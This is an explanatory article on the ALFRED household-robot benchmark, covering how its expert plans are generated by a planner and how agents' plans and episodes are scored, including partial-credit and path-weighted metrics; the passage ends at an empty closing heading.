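# The ALFRED benchmark for household tasks and how predicted plans are scored against expert plans

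## What ALFRED asks an agent to do

ALFRED is a benchmark for simulated household robots. Researchers use it to compare programs, called agents, on a fixed set of chores written in English. For the chore "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter," the agent starts somewhere in a kitchen that it sees only through a camera. It has to find a knife and a potato, cut the potato, put the knife down, heat a slice in the microwave and set that slice on a counter.

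*ALFRED* (2019), by Shridhar, Han and colleagues, introduced the benchmark, whose name is short for Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives. A directive is the English text that the agent receives, made up of a one-sentence goal and, optionally, a list of step-by-step instructions. For each task, the dataset also stores a reference plan produced by a planning program, and researchers often score an agent's plan by how well it agrees with the reference. ALFRED is still in regular use. For instance, *AtomTree* (2026), by Zhai, Sha and Li, used it to test a planner based on a large language model.

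### The rooms and the chores

The chores take place in AI2-THOR, a simulator that runs on a video-game engine. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes 120 rooms, which 3D artists modelled by hand from photographs. ALFRED uses 30 kitchens, 30 bathrooms, 30 bedrooms and 30 living rooms. Each task stays inside one room. Many objects can change state. For example, an agent can open a microwave, slice a loaf or turn on a tap. Objects that can hold other objects, such as sinks, fridges and tabletops, are called receptacles. An action fails if its conditions are not met, so an agent cannot open the microwave from across the kitchen.

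In ALFRED's simplified physics, the robot has no arm, and whatever it picks up floats in front of the camera (Chalvatzaki, Younes and colleagues, *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs*, 2023). It can hold only one object at a time, so an agent holding a knife must put it down before picking up the slice it has just cut. The potato directive doesn't specify where to put the knife.

Every ALFRED task belongs to one of seven types. *ESCAPE* (Qian et al., 2026) reduces each type to a template of core steps, which the table lists without movement.

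| Task type | Example of a goal | Core steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Put a watch on a table | pick up, put |
| Pick Two & Place | Put two pencils in a drawer | pick up, put, pick up, put |
| Stack & Place | Put a bowl with a spoon in it on the table | pick up spoon, put in bowl, pick up bowl, put |
| Clean & Place | Wash a towel and put it back on the shelf | pick up, clean, put |
| Heat & Place | Put a cooked potato slice on the counter | pick up, heat, put |
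| Cool & Place | Put a slice of cold lettuce on a counter | pick up, cool, put |
| Examine in Light | Examine a book with a lamp | pick up, switch on lamp |

A task can also include slicing, which adds three core steps because the agent must pick up a knife, cut, and put the knife down. The agent that Qian and colleagues built works out the task type from the directive, then four further values (the object, the destination, any container that has to move, and whether to slice), and fills in the template. This design works because the chores are so regular, but that regularity also makes skill on ALFRED rather weak evidence of how an agent would handle a chore outside the seven types.

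### What the agent sees and does

At each moment the agent gets a colour image from its own viewpoint and picks one of 13 low-level actions. Five of them move the agent or its camera: MoveAhead, RotateLeft, RotateRight, LookUp and LookDown. Each rotation turns the agent 90 degrees, and each look up or down tilts the camera 15 degrees, according to the *ALFRED Dataset for ABP* page. Seven act on objects: Pickup, Put, Open, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff and Slice. The last, Stop, ends the episode, which is one attempt at one task.

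For the seven object actions, the agent must mark the object in the image with a pixel mask, a yes or no for every pixel, rather than only name it. The simulator compares this mask with the true outlines of the objects in view and identifies the target using "intersection over union", which is the area the mask and object share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the apple fills 1,000 pixels, the mask covers 900, and 800 of those lie on the apple. Together they cover 1,100 pixels, so the intersection over union is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. An agent that correctly plans to pick up a knife can still pick up the spoon beside it if its mask is wrong.

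The official ALFRED leaderboard rules allow an agent only colour images and the directive at test time, with no depth readings or list of objects in the room. Researchers who run their own tests sometimes relax these rules. *AgentSpec* (2026), which compares ways of building agents, uses seven ALFRED tasks, one per type, and gives the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 metres. This is easier than the leaderboard's version, so two results reported on ALFRED may not be comparable.

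Some actions cannot be undone. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to wash an apple and put it in the fridge, but slices the only apple in the kitchen. No later action can make the apple whole, so the agent can no longer complete the task. This is one reason why an agent cannot just try things and back up when they go wrong. Another is that choosing from 12 actions at each of 50 steps gives 12^50, or about 10^54, possible sequences, even before the choice of masks. Irreversible actions also mean that mistakes in a plan differ greatly in their consequences. An unnecessary walk to the sink wastes some time, while an unnecessary cut can make the goal unreachable, although each is a single wrong step in the plan.

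### The size of the dataset

ALFRED contains 8,055 expert demonstrations, each a recording of one successful run by a planning program with full knowledge of the room. They cover 2,685 combinations of task type, objects and room. Each combination has three demonstrations, which start with the agent and the objects in different places. The average demonstration takes about 50 low-level actions, and the full set contains 428,322 image-action pairs.

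At least three people watched a video of each demonstration and each wrote a directive for it, for a total of 25,743. The directives therefore describe solutions that already existed, and several differently worded directives share one reference plan.

Shridhar and colleagues divide the directives by room. "Seen" test tasks are new demonstrations in rooms that also appear in the training data, and "unseen" test tasks are set in rooms that do not.

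| Part of the dataset | Directives | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 21,023 | 108 |
| Validation, seen | 820 | 88 |
| Validation, unseen | 821 | 4 |
| Test, seen | 1,533 | 107 |
| Test, unseen | 1,529 | 8 |

The directives in these five parts add up to 25,726, seventeen fewer than the headline figure, and some later papers, including *ESCAPE*, give the lower number. The unseen test's 1,529 directives describe only about 500 demonstrations in eight rooms, because each demonstration has about three directives.

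### Three things that papers call a plan

The dataset represents the potato task at three levels of detail, and papers have used the word "plan" for all three. The table shows each level for one demonstration, with one annotator's instructions shortened.

| Step | Step-by-step instruction | High-level plan | Low-level actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn right, walk to the table | (go to, table) | turns and steps |
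| 2 | Take the knife | (pick up, knife, table) | Pickup |
| 3 | Cut the potato | (slice, potato, table) | Slice |
| 4 | Walk to the counter by the bread | (go to, counter) | turns and steps |
| 5 | Leave the knife near the soap | (put, knife, counter) | Put |
| 6 | Return to the table | (go to, table) | turns and steps |
| 7 | Take a slice of potato | (pick up, potato slice, table) | Pickup |
| 8 | Walk over to the stove | (go to, microwave) | turns and steps |
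| 9 | Cook the slice and take it out | (heat, potato slice, microwave) | Open, Put, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Open, Pickup, Close |
| 10 | Return to the counter by the bread | (go to, counter) | turns and steps |
| 11 | Put the slice down | (put, potato slice, counter) | Put |

The step-by-step instructions are part of the directive, so they are input. Some agents use them, but Zhai and colleagues discard them and work from the one-sentence goal because, they argue, people seldom spell out every step. The low-level actions are what the simulator executes. The high-level plan sits between the instructions and these actions, and is a sequence of steps that each pair an action with its objects. Most comparisons with the reference plan are made at this level, so "plan" alone will mean the high-level plan from here on. Scoring by the final state of the room requires the low-level actions to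 be executed, but does not compare them one by one with the expert's.

Papers use different vocabularies even for high-level plans. *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision* (Jansen, 2020) uses eight commands (go to, pick up, put, cool, heat, clean, slice, toggle) with up to two objects each, and its plans run from 3 to 20 steps, with an average of 7.5. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) also has eight actions, but "heat" is not one of them, so its planner must list the opening, closing and switching separately. Replacing the single heating step in the table with the eight actions beside it lengthens the 11-step potato plan to 18 steps, although the agent does the same things in the kitchen. *Embodied CoT Distillation From LLM To Off-the-shelf Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses "plan" for a single next step, such as "go to the stove-burner". A percentage of correct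 plans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of plan the paper counted.

The English and the high-level plan also differ in vocabulary, because annotators wrote in their own words while a plan has to use the simulator's object classes. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a directive that mentions a "white table". The simulator has no such class, only classes such as DiningTable, SideTable and CoffeeTable, so the agent has to work out which one the annotator meant.

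The part of an agent that turns each high-level step into low-level actions is its controller. Given (go to, table), a typical controller consults a map that the agent has built up from its images, computes a short path and issues the turns and steps. Song and colleagues put the division of labour into a formula. Let I be the instruction, E the environment, L_h the high-level plan and L_l the low-level actions. Then

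P(L_l | I, L_h, E) = P(L_l | L_h, E)

Once the high-level plan is fixed, the controller no longer uses the English instructions, so the plan must already capture everything the agent needs from them.

Researchers score plans separately largely because the final state of the room does not show why an agent failed. Its plan may have been wrong, or its controller may have steered it into a chair while following a good plan. Zhai and colleagues sorted the failures of an earlier agent, FLARE, on validation tasks in seen rooms. Planning errors made up 38.9% of failures on tasks whose reference plan had at most seven steps, and 68.7% on tasks with longer plans.

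### One goal, many plans

The planning program that generated the demonstrations reads PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for actions, states and goals. *Understanding Natural Language in Context* (Levy and Karpas, 2022) describes a state of the world as a set of facts. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), adds the facts add(*a*) and removes the facts del(*a*). It is possible in a state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). For example, a simplified slicing action would require the agent to hold a knife and stand at the potato. It would remove "the potato is whole" and add "the potato is sliced". If no action ever adds "the potato is whole", slicing is irreversible. A plan works if each step is possible when it is reached and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

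A goal condition is a fact that must hold at the end of an episode. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average. The task of putting a heated potato slice on a counter has four: a potato is sliced, a potato slice is heated, a potato slice rests on a counter, and the same slice is both heated and on the counter.

None of the four mentions the knife or specifies a particular potato or counter. The PDDL goal for a plain pick-and-place task, shown on the project's *Data Generation* page, is equally loose. It requires some object of the right type to be in some receptacle of the right type, with all doors closed. In a kitchen with three apples and two counters, six pairings would satisfy the goal of putting an apple on a counter, and the order of the steps could also vary.

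Jansen examined 100 plans from his language model that did not match the reference. A few differed only by adding a harmless step or doing two independent things in the opposite order, and he judged that an agent following them would probably have completed the task.

An even simpler plan would also complete the potato task. In the reference plan, the agent carries the knife to the counter and then walks back for the slice. It could instead put the knife down on the table in front of it, pick up the slice and go straight to the microwave. This would meet all four goal conditions in nine steps rather than eleven, but the dataset stores only one plan for each demonstration, and here it stores the eleven-step plan.

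## How the expert plans are made

Shridhar and colleagues used a planning program to generate all of ALFRED's demonstrations. People only described afterward, in English, what the simulated robot had done. As a result, the reference plans contain details that nobody asked for, such as the detour to the counter with the knife.

### Sampling a task

The pipeline starts with five values, which Shridhar and colleagues write as (t, s, o, r, m): the task type, the room, the class of object to pick up, the class of receptacle where it must end up, and a second object class used only in Stack & Place tasks, such as the bowl that carries a spoon. Any value the task type does not need stays empty. For the potato task, the values are Heat & Place, a kitchen, potato, counter and nothing. A further setting adds slicing to the task.

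The sampling program counts what the existing tasks contain and favours whatever is rare. If apples have come up more often than plungers, for example, the plunger ranks higher for the next task. This is meant to make guessing less effective. If most kitchen tasks involved heating a potato, an agent could ignore the directive, heat a potato and be right fairly often. But the resulting mix of chores is artificial, so an agent's average score on ALFRED does not estimate how many of the chores in a real home it could do.

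Next, the simulator loads the room and places the agent and movable objects at random. It makes a new arrangement for each of the three demonstrations that share a set of values, so the potato might be on the table in one and in the fridge in another. The goal "Put a cooked potato slice on the counter" fits both, but the two plans would have to start differently.

### Solving it with a planner

The pipeline then translates the room into PDDL, which has two parts, as Levy and Karpas explain. The domain contains the object types and the preconditions and effects of each action, and it stays the same from task to task. The problem lists the objects in one particular room, their current state and the goal. If a slice counts simply as a sliced potato, the goal of the potato task is

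∃p ∃c: potato(p) ∧ counter(c) ∧ sliced(p) ∧ hot(p) ∧ on(p, c)

In words, there must be some potato p and some counter c such that p is sliced, hot and on c.

The planner's goals can also include conditions that a directive leaves out. In the example on the *Data Generation* page, "put the apple in the microwave", all doors must end up closed, so the planner has to shut the microwave even if the directive doesn't mention the door.

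The planner is FF, short for Fast-Forward, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel developed around 2000. FF searches forward from the starting state and estimates how far each state it reaches is from the goal. To get the estimate, it solves an easier problem in which actions never remove any facts, which amounts to setting del(*a*) = ∅ for every action *a*. In this easier kitchen the agent's hand still counts as empty after it picks up the knife, so it never has to put the knife down. Eight steps are enough:

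1. go to the table
2. pick up the knife
3. slice the potato
4. pick up a slice
5. go to the microwave
6. heat the slice
7. go to the counter
8. put the slice on the counter

A real solution needs at least nine, because the agent must free its hand before taking the slice. The estimate is quick to compute and usually steers the search in a useful direction, but it can be wrong. The original version of FF also stops at the first plan it finds, without looking for a shorter one.

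Many attempts fail. Sometimes FF finds no plan for the arrangement of the room, and sometimes the plan fails in the simulator, for example because the robot runs into a wall or opens a door onto itself. The pipeline automatically discards both kinds of attempt. The *Data Generation* page warns people who run the code that they might see a lot of failed executions.

The last check replays each saved demonstration from its starting arrangement to confirm that the stored actions and masks still work. On the released training and validation tasks, more than 99% of replays succeed. The rest fail because the simulator does not behave exactly the same way on every run.

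Because of this filtering, a reference plan is good evidence that its task is possible, but it gives no evidence that a different plan would fail. The pipeline needs only one solution and never tests others. The filtering also removes the arrangements in which the robot got stuck, where an agent might well have struggled too.

The evidence applies to the simulator, not to PDDL in general. Levy and Karpas wrote their own PDDL version of the ALFRED tasks and dropped the samples whose reference plan did not reach the goal under that version's rules.

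### How good an expert the planner is

The "expert" in ALFRED is a program with a complete description of the room. *SPRINT* (2023), which presents a method for training robots on such demonstrations, calls the planner "optimal". FF does not guarantee optimal plans, and if optimal means using the fewest high-level steps, the potato plan is a counterexample, because it takes eleven steps where nine would do. The knife started on the table, so there was room to put it back there.

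The planner's full information probably matters more than a few wasted steps. The planner gets the position of every object, including those behind closed doors, so the reference plans contain no searching. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen would look around and open some cupboards.

Chalvatzaki and colleagues give an example of how this affects a planner that works from text. They trained a small language model on ALFRED's plans and gave it the goal "Put the soap into the drawer", with no description of the room. Its plan began by going to the countertop and picking up the soap there. They point out that the soap could have been anywhere the simulator allows, and that the model had picked the most likely place. If the soap had been in a cabinet, the expert's plan would have started at the cabinet, and the model could not have worked that out from the goal sentence.

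Some researchers adjust the plans for this reason. *EmbodiedBrain* (2025) converts them into training data for a model that plans from images. Its pipeline captures six panoramic images per task and checks whether the target of each walk is visible. If the target is not visible, the "go to" step becomes a "find" step. The resulting plan is closer to what an agent without the expert's information could reasonably produce.

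The planner's output is also very repetitive. DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, found that many high-level plans in the validation data also occur in the training data. Removing these duplicates cut the seen validation set from 820 directives to 244, a drop of about 70%, and the unseen set from 821 to 298, a drop of about 64%. The low-level actions did not overlap like this, since each room and starting position requires its own path. An agent can therefore reproduce many of the reference plans for unfamiliar rooms by repeating sequences from training, so agreement with the expert is weaker evidence of planning ability than it might seem.

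### What the dataset stores

ALFRED stores each demonstration as a structured text file, along with the images. One small file in this format records the agent examining an alarm clock under a desk lamp.

| Part of the file | What it contains | In the alarm clock file |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The room, the agent's starting position and the positions of objects | Agent at x = 4.75, z = 2.5 |
| Task parameters | Target object, destination, movable container, lamp, slicing | AlarmClock, DeskLamp, no slicing |
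| High-level plan | The planner's steps in order | Go to desk, pick up alarm clock, go to desk lamp, switch on lamp, end |
| Low-level actions | Each primitive move, with a mask if it involves an object | 21 actions |
| Images | Every frame, with the number of the step it belongs to | 152 frames |

The file has more frames than actions because it contains filler frames that smooth the video. The format also includes the annotators' texts and the votes on them.

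Each step of the high-level plan appears in two versions, one general and one specific to the room. The general version of the first step is "GotoLocation" with the argument "desk". The specific version gives the destination as loc|23|13|0|60. The first two numbers are positions on a grid with a spacing of 0.25 metres, the third is the direction the agent faces, and the last is the downward tilt of its camera in degrees. In the low-level actions, the agent starts at (4.75, 2.5), takes four 0.25-metre steps along one axis and three along the other, and arrives at (5.75, 3.25), which matches the grid position (23 × 0.25, 13 × 0.25). Another spot in front of the desk might have worked just as well.

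For the second step, the general version contains only the class "alarmclock". The specific version has the identifier AlarmClock|+05.77|+00.69|+03.84, made up of the object's class and coordinates, and a similar identifier for the desk on which the clock stands. A researcher who wants the step in the form (pick up, alarm clock, desk) therefore needs the specific version. Comparing plans by identifier is also stricter, because a plan that used a second alarm clock on the same desk would match the reference by class but not by identifier.

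The files leave out some of what a planner would need to make a new plan. Levy and Karpas found that the samples list only some of the objects in the room and give their coordinates without relations such as "the knife is on the table". They had to load each room into the simulator to work out which objects were on or inside others. Chalvatzaki and colleagues replayed the demonstrations to get a full list of objects with positions and rotations. The stored text is enough to compare a new plan with the expert's, but checking whether the new plan would work takes considerably more effort, which may be partly why comparison is so popular.

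### The English came last

Shridhar and colleagues hired the annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker watched a video with coloured bars beneath it that marked off sub-goals, such as walking to the knife or heating the slice. These divisions came from the planner's high-level plan. The worker wrote an instruction for each segment, as if telling a "smart robot" what to do, and then summed up the goal in one sentence.

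Other workers then checked the directives. They saw the three directives for a demonstration side by side, without the video, and judged whether all three described the same actions. If not, they chose the one that differed most. At least two workers voted, with a third to break ties. When a majority picked the same directive, Shridhar and colleagues removed it and had someone else write a new one. The rejected directives typically named the wrong object, such as an egg instead of a potato, or the wrong direction.

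This check is good at catching one careless annotator out of three. But it compares the directives only with one another, so it can't catch a mistake that all three share, and voters may overlook a small discrepancy. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) reprints one of the potato directives, which has such a discrepancy. The annotator directs the robot across the room until it faces the counter, and then writes "Put knife down on the table." Another annotator, who had watched the same video, told the robot to leave the knife near the soap, on the counter. An agent that took the first directive literally would plan to put the knife somewhere the expert didn't, and under exact match that alone would make its plan incorrect.

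Because the segments follow the plan, each step usually has its own instruction. Every walk gets one, and according to *SPRINT*, nearly half of the instructions in ALFRED are directions for getting around. *SPRINT* merges each walk with the action after it and keeps only the instruction for that action, which reduces 141,000 annotated pieces of demonstration to 73,000. Merging walks this way would shorten the potato plan from eleven steps to six, because five of its steps are walks.

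The step-by-step instructions in a directive reveal more of the expert's choices than the goal does. The one-sentence potato goal doesn't mention a knife. The instructions include the trip to the counter, but only because the annotators had seen the robot make it. An agent has a reason to copy this detour only if it receives the instructions, so an agent given just the goal can leave it out without having misunderstood anything. Even with the instructions, an agent would not learn which grid position the expert stood on.

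In their main experiment, DeChant and Bauer repeated the annotation process with a language model in place of the workers. They trained the model to write the one-sentence goal from a high-level plan, then checked 50 of its sentences by hand and found no errors in 98% of them. Going from plan to goal is easy because it mostly means leaving out details. An agent on ALFRED has to do the reverse and fill in those details, which the goal alone often does not determine.

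### The potato example

The table shows the reference plan for the potato task next to two alternatives, for comparing the scoring methods. The reference plan is reconstructed from the published annotations, with one step for each instruction. Plans A and B are invented examples. All three start from the same kitchen arrangement, with the knife and potato on the table, and use the same knife, potato, microwave and counter.

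| Reference step | Reference plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (go to, table) | (go to, table) | (go to, table) |
| 2 | (pick up, knife, table) | (pick up, knife, table) | (pick up, knife, table) |
| 3 | (slice, potato, table) | (slice, potato, table) | (slice, potato, table) |
| 4 | (go to, counter) | (put, knife, table) | (go to, counter) |
| 5 | (put, knife, counter) | – | (put, knife, counter) |
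| 6 | (go to, table) | – | (go to, table) |
| 7 | (pick up, potato slice, table) | (pick up, potato slice, table) | (pick up, potato slice, table) |
| 8 | (go to, microwave) | (go to, microwave) | (go to, microwave) |
| 9 | (heat, potato slice, microwave) | (heat, potato slice, microwave) | – |
| 10 | (go to, counter) | (go to, counter) | (go to, counter) |
| 11 | (put, potato slice, counter) | (put, potato slice, counter) | (put, potato slice, counter) |
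| Number of steps | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The dashes only keep matching steps in the same row. In Plan A itself, picking up the slice is the fifth step.

Plan A, the nine-step solution, replaces steps 4 to 6 of the reference plan with one step, in which the agent puts the knife back on the table. In both plans, the agent is then standing at the table with an empty hand and a sliced potato in front of it, which is all it needs to pick up a slice. Only the knife's position differs, and the remaining steps are the same.

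Plan B is the reference plan without step 9. The agent carries the slice to the microwave, does not heat it, and carries it on to the counter. No later step depends on the slice being hot, so the simulator would run the plan to the end without an error, leaving a raw slice on the counter.

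## Scoring by the state of the house at the end

ALFRED's official score depends on the state of the room when an episode ends, so Plan A's hot potato slice passes and Plan B's raw one fails. The scoring program doesn't use the agent's high-level plan.

### Task success and partial credit

Task success is 1 if every goal condition holds when the episode ends, and otherwise 0. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, apply the same rule to ten recent models on 157 planning tasks, 20 of which come from ALFRED. If s_T is the final state and g_1 to g_K are the conditions, then

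Success(s_T) = 1 if g_1(s_T) ∧ g_2(s_T) ∧ … ∧ g_K(s_T), and 0 otherwise

An agent's report that it has finished does not affect the result, so an agent that reports this while the slice is still in the microwave fails.

Goal-condition success gives partial credit by dividing the number of conditions that hold at the end by the total number in the task. The table shows this score for Plans A and B and for two other possible endings, assuming the controller carries out every step correctly.

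| Ending | Potato sliced | A slice heated | A slice on a counter | Same slice heated and on a counter | Goal-condition success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4/4 | 1 |
| Plan B | yes | no | yes | no | 2/4 | 0 |
| Heated slice left on the table | yes | yes | no | no | 2/4 | 0 |
| One slice heated, a different one put on the counter | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 | 0 |

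Plan B leaves out one step but fails two conditions, because the last condition also requires heating. The size of the penalty depends on the task. *One Step at a Time* (Song, Kil and colleagues, 2022) lists three conditions for a whole potato: it is heated, it is on the counter, and it is both at once. An agent that skips the microwave scores 33% on this task, but 50% on another potato task.

Shridhar and colleagues accept any potato slice on any counter, so Plan A would lose no marks by using a second potato. But an agent could also get full marks after putting the potato on the wrong counter. The goal in Song, Kil and colleagues' example is "Put a hot potato on the counter to the right of the sink", and none of the three conditions involves the sink.

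The score can also be too strict, because the simulator's rules about heat differ from common sense. Comments in one user's modified copy of the evaluation program, *alfred / models /eval /eval_task.py* on Hugging Face, list stored plans that failed the final check. Three of these plans heated a whole apple or potato before cutting it, and the slices did not count as heated. Most people would accept a potato cooked in that order, but under ALFRED's conditions, a slice of it on the counter would earn 2/4, the same as Plan B's raw slice.

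### Weighting by the length of the path

Task success doesn't depend on how long the agent takes. Shridhar and colleagues therefore also report a path-weighted version of both scores:

p = s × L* / max(L*, L)

Here s is the task success or goal-condition success of one episode, L is the number of low-level actions the agent took, and L* is the number in the expert demonstration. Suppose the potato demonstration has 60 actions. An agent that follows Plan A without getting lost might need 50. Since max(60, 50) is 60, its weight is 60/60, so it keeps its full score but gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the expert. If the agent gets lost and takes 120 actions, the weight is 60/120 and its score drops to 0.5. Plan B, carried out in 58 actions, has a path-weighted goal-condition success of 0.5 × 60/60, which is also 0.5. The slow run of Plan A and the run of Plan B therefore have the same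 path-weighted goal-condition success, although their path-weighted task success is 0.5 and 0 respectively.

The formula comes from research on robots that only have to reach a place. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) compares the agent's path with the shortest possible path to the goal. ALFRED uses the length of the expert's demonstration instead, and this is the only way the expert affects the score. The expert's detour with the knife makes L* larger. If the expert had left the knife on the table and finished in 50 actions, an agent that took 60 would get 50/60, or 0.83, instead of 1. The expert's knowledge of the room makes L* smaller, so an agent that sensibly opens two cupboards to find a potato loses credit for searching.

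ALFRED counts actions, while the original formula measures distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises the distance version because pausing or turning on the spot adds no distance. In ALFRED, a 90-degree turn counts as much as a step forward.

A path-weighted average is hard to interpret without the plain success rate beside it. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an example from the 2018 paper: an average of 0.5 can mean that a robot completed half its tasks by the best route, or all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. In results that Song, Kil and colleagues collected in 2022, an agent called ABP completed 15.43% of the test tasks in unseen rooms, but its path-weighted success was only 1.08%. Very roughly, its successful runs took 14 times as many actions as the expert's. Two other agents, HLSM and M-Track, tied at 16.29% task success. M-Track had higher path-weighted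 success (7.66% to 4.34%), and HLSM had higher goal-condition success (27.24% to 22.60%). Which agent is better depends on whether wasted motion or partial progress on failed tasks matters more.

To combine episodes, the Hugging Face copy of the program multiplies each path-weighted score by L* again and divides the total by the sum of all the L* values, so longer tasks count for more. For example, if two tasks have demonstrations of 20 and 80 actions, an agent that completes only the short one, at the expert's pace, has a plain average of 0.5 but a combined score of 20/100, or 0.2. An agent that completes only the long one at the same pace gets 0.8.

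The same code pools goal conditions across episodes, whereas Shridhar and colleagues describe averaging the episodes' scores. If an agent meets 2 of 4 conditions on one task and 1 of 1 on another, the average is 75% and the pooled score is 3/5, or 60%. Small differences between published goal-condition scores may therefore come from how the episodes were combined.

### Limits, replays and a human trial

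An episode ends early if it goes over 1,000 steps or has more than 10 failed actions. Walking into a wall or trying to pick up a counter top counts as a failed action. An agent with a perfect plan can therefore fail by repeatedly bumping into a chair before it reaches the microwave. In the Hugging Face copy, the program checks the goal conditions once, after the episode has ended for any reason. An agent that puts the hot slice on the counter and then wanders until the limit still succeeds, as long as it doesn't pick the slice up again.

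Researchers who run their own tests can set other limits. Huang and colleagues allowed 120 environment steps and 20 minutes per episode for their ALFRED cases, among other restrictions. Two papers can therefore report "task success" on ALFRED after giving their agents quite different chances to recover from mistakes.

For the official leaderboard, a team runs its agent on the test tasks and submits a file of the agent's actions. According to ALFRED's leaderboard page, the server replays these actions and computes task success, goal-condition success and the path-weighted version of each, separately for seen and unseen rooms. Success in unseen rooms is the main score. Each team may submit only once every seven days and is supposed to tune its agent on the validation tasks. These rules make it harder to improve a score by trial and error on the test set.

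The server replays the actions but does not run the agent, so the agent cannot react if an object slips during the replay. The simulator has to behave as it did on the team's computer, and the code that Shridhar and colleagues released requires a specific version, AI2-THOR 2.1.0. The action file also does not directly show what the agent saw, so the leaderboard's rule against extra sensors depends largely on teams answering honestly when asked whether they used any.

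Shridhar and colleagues tested whether people could do the tasks under the same restrictions. They gave five participants 20 directives each, drawn at random from the unseen test set. After getting used to the simulator, the participants worked with a keyboard and mouse and completed 91 of the 100 tasks. Their path-weighted success was 85.8%, so they needed only slightly more actions than the expert on the tasks they completed.

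This is good evidence that most directives contain enough information to do the task. It is weaker as a human standard for agents to beat, because only five people did the tasks, and with 100 tasks, statistical uncertainty alone puts the success rate between about 84% and 95%. The nine failures could be due to unclear directives or the participants' own slips, and the final state doesn't show which. Average goal-condition success was 94.5%, so the nine failed tasks earned about 39% partial credit on average.

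### What the 2019 baseline earned

Shridhar and colleagues first tested a neural network trained to imitate the expert. At every step it received the current image, the directive and its own previous action, and predicted the expert's next action and mask. They also trained some versions to estimate progress through the task, which they called progress monitoring. They then tested versions without the directive or without the images. The table gives the test results in percent.

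| Agent | Task success, seen | Goal-condition success, seen | Task success, unseen | Goal-condition success, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Baseline with progress monitoring | 4.0 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Baseline given only the goal sentence | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Baseline without language | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Baseline without vision | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
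| People | – | – | 91.0 | 94.5 |

Later agents do far better, but these scores are still useful for judging what partial credit measures. In unseen rooms, the baseline met about 7% of the goal conditions, and the version without language met 6.6%. An agent that could not read the directive therefore earned almost as much partial credit as the baseline, so the baseline's score is weak evidence that it had learned part of the job. The gap was larger in seen rooms, so the language made some difference there.

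Shridhar and colleagues explain that the version without language met some conditions by handling familiar objects. The version without vision followed the walking directions and used memorised masks for objects such as microwaves, which tend to be in the middle of the image.

An agent may get some credit without doing anything. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to wash a towel that is on a shelf and put it back on the shelf. By analogy with the whole potato, the three conditions would be that a towel is clean, that a towel is on a shelf, and that the same towel is both. The second is already true at the start, so an agent that stopped immediately would get 1/3. In another example, the agent has to put a slice of cold lettuce on a counter. The lettuce is already on a counter, so one cut would meet two of the four conditions.

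Task success has much less of this problem. An agent that chose random actions and masks completed no tasks, even with no limit on failed actions. But task success can't separate weak agents from one another. On 1,529 directives, the baseline's 0.5% is about eight successes, and the 0.2% for the version without language is about three.

Some benchmarks still use partial credit as their main score. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, ranks entries by the share of goal conditions met at the end, averaged over 100 tasks. According to the challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, efficiency measures only break ties, and they are scaled to the average of 200 human demonstrations per task. The human average is probably a fairer basis for comparison than a single run by a planner that already knew where everything was. When a benchmark uses partial credit, the ALFRED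 results suggest also publishing the score of an agent that does nothing or never receives the directive.

### Testing one step at a time

A task success rate near zero doesn't show which parts of a task an agent can do, so Shridhar and colleagues added a sub-goal test. The simulator makes the agent follow the expert's path up to some point, such as just after picking up the knife. The agent must then complete the next sub-goal on its own, for example walking to the potato, using the full directive and the current image. The table shows path-weighted success on the validation tasks, in percent.

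| Sub-goal | Baseline with progress monitoring, seen | Baseline with progress monitoring, unseen | Without language, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | 51 | 22 | 17 |
| Pick up | 32 | 21 | 9 |
| Put | 81 | 46 | 31 |
| Cool | 88 | 92 | 75 |
| Heat | 85 | 89 | 86 |
| Clean | 81 | 57 | 13 |
| Slice | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| Toggle | 100 | 32 | 4 |

Heating was easy even without the directive, because an agent holding food at a microwave has few other things to do, and microwaves look similar across kitchens. Walking, picking up objects and slicing were much harder.

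High scores on single steps can still add up to almost nothing. The potato plan has five walks, two pick-ups, one cut, two put-downs and one heating. Treating the seen-room scores as independent probabilities gives

0.51⁵ × 0.32² × 0.25 × 0.81² × 0.85 ≈ 0.0005

or about one success in 2,000 attempts. This is only a rough figure, because path weighting pushes the scores below the true success rates and one mistake makes others more likely. It does show why an average of 68% across the eight sub-goals in seen rooms was compatible with a task success of 4%.

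The sub-goal test measures how well an agent can continue someone else's plan, so it relies on the expert more than any other official measure does. At step 5 of the potato plan, the agent takes over at the counter with the knife in its hand, because that is where the expert went. It starts there even if it would have followed Plan A and left the knife on the table.

*Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes the most common navigation failure of its agent on ALFRED. The agent is told "Go to the table" and does so, but the next instruction is to pick up a remote control on the far side of the table. The walk counts as a failure because of what the expert did next, even though the agent followed the first instruction.

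### What the final state leaves out

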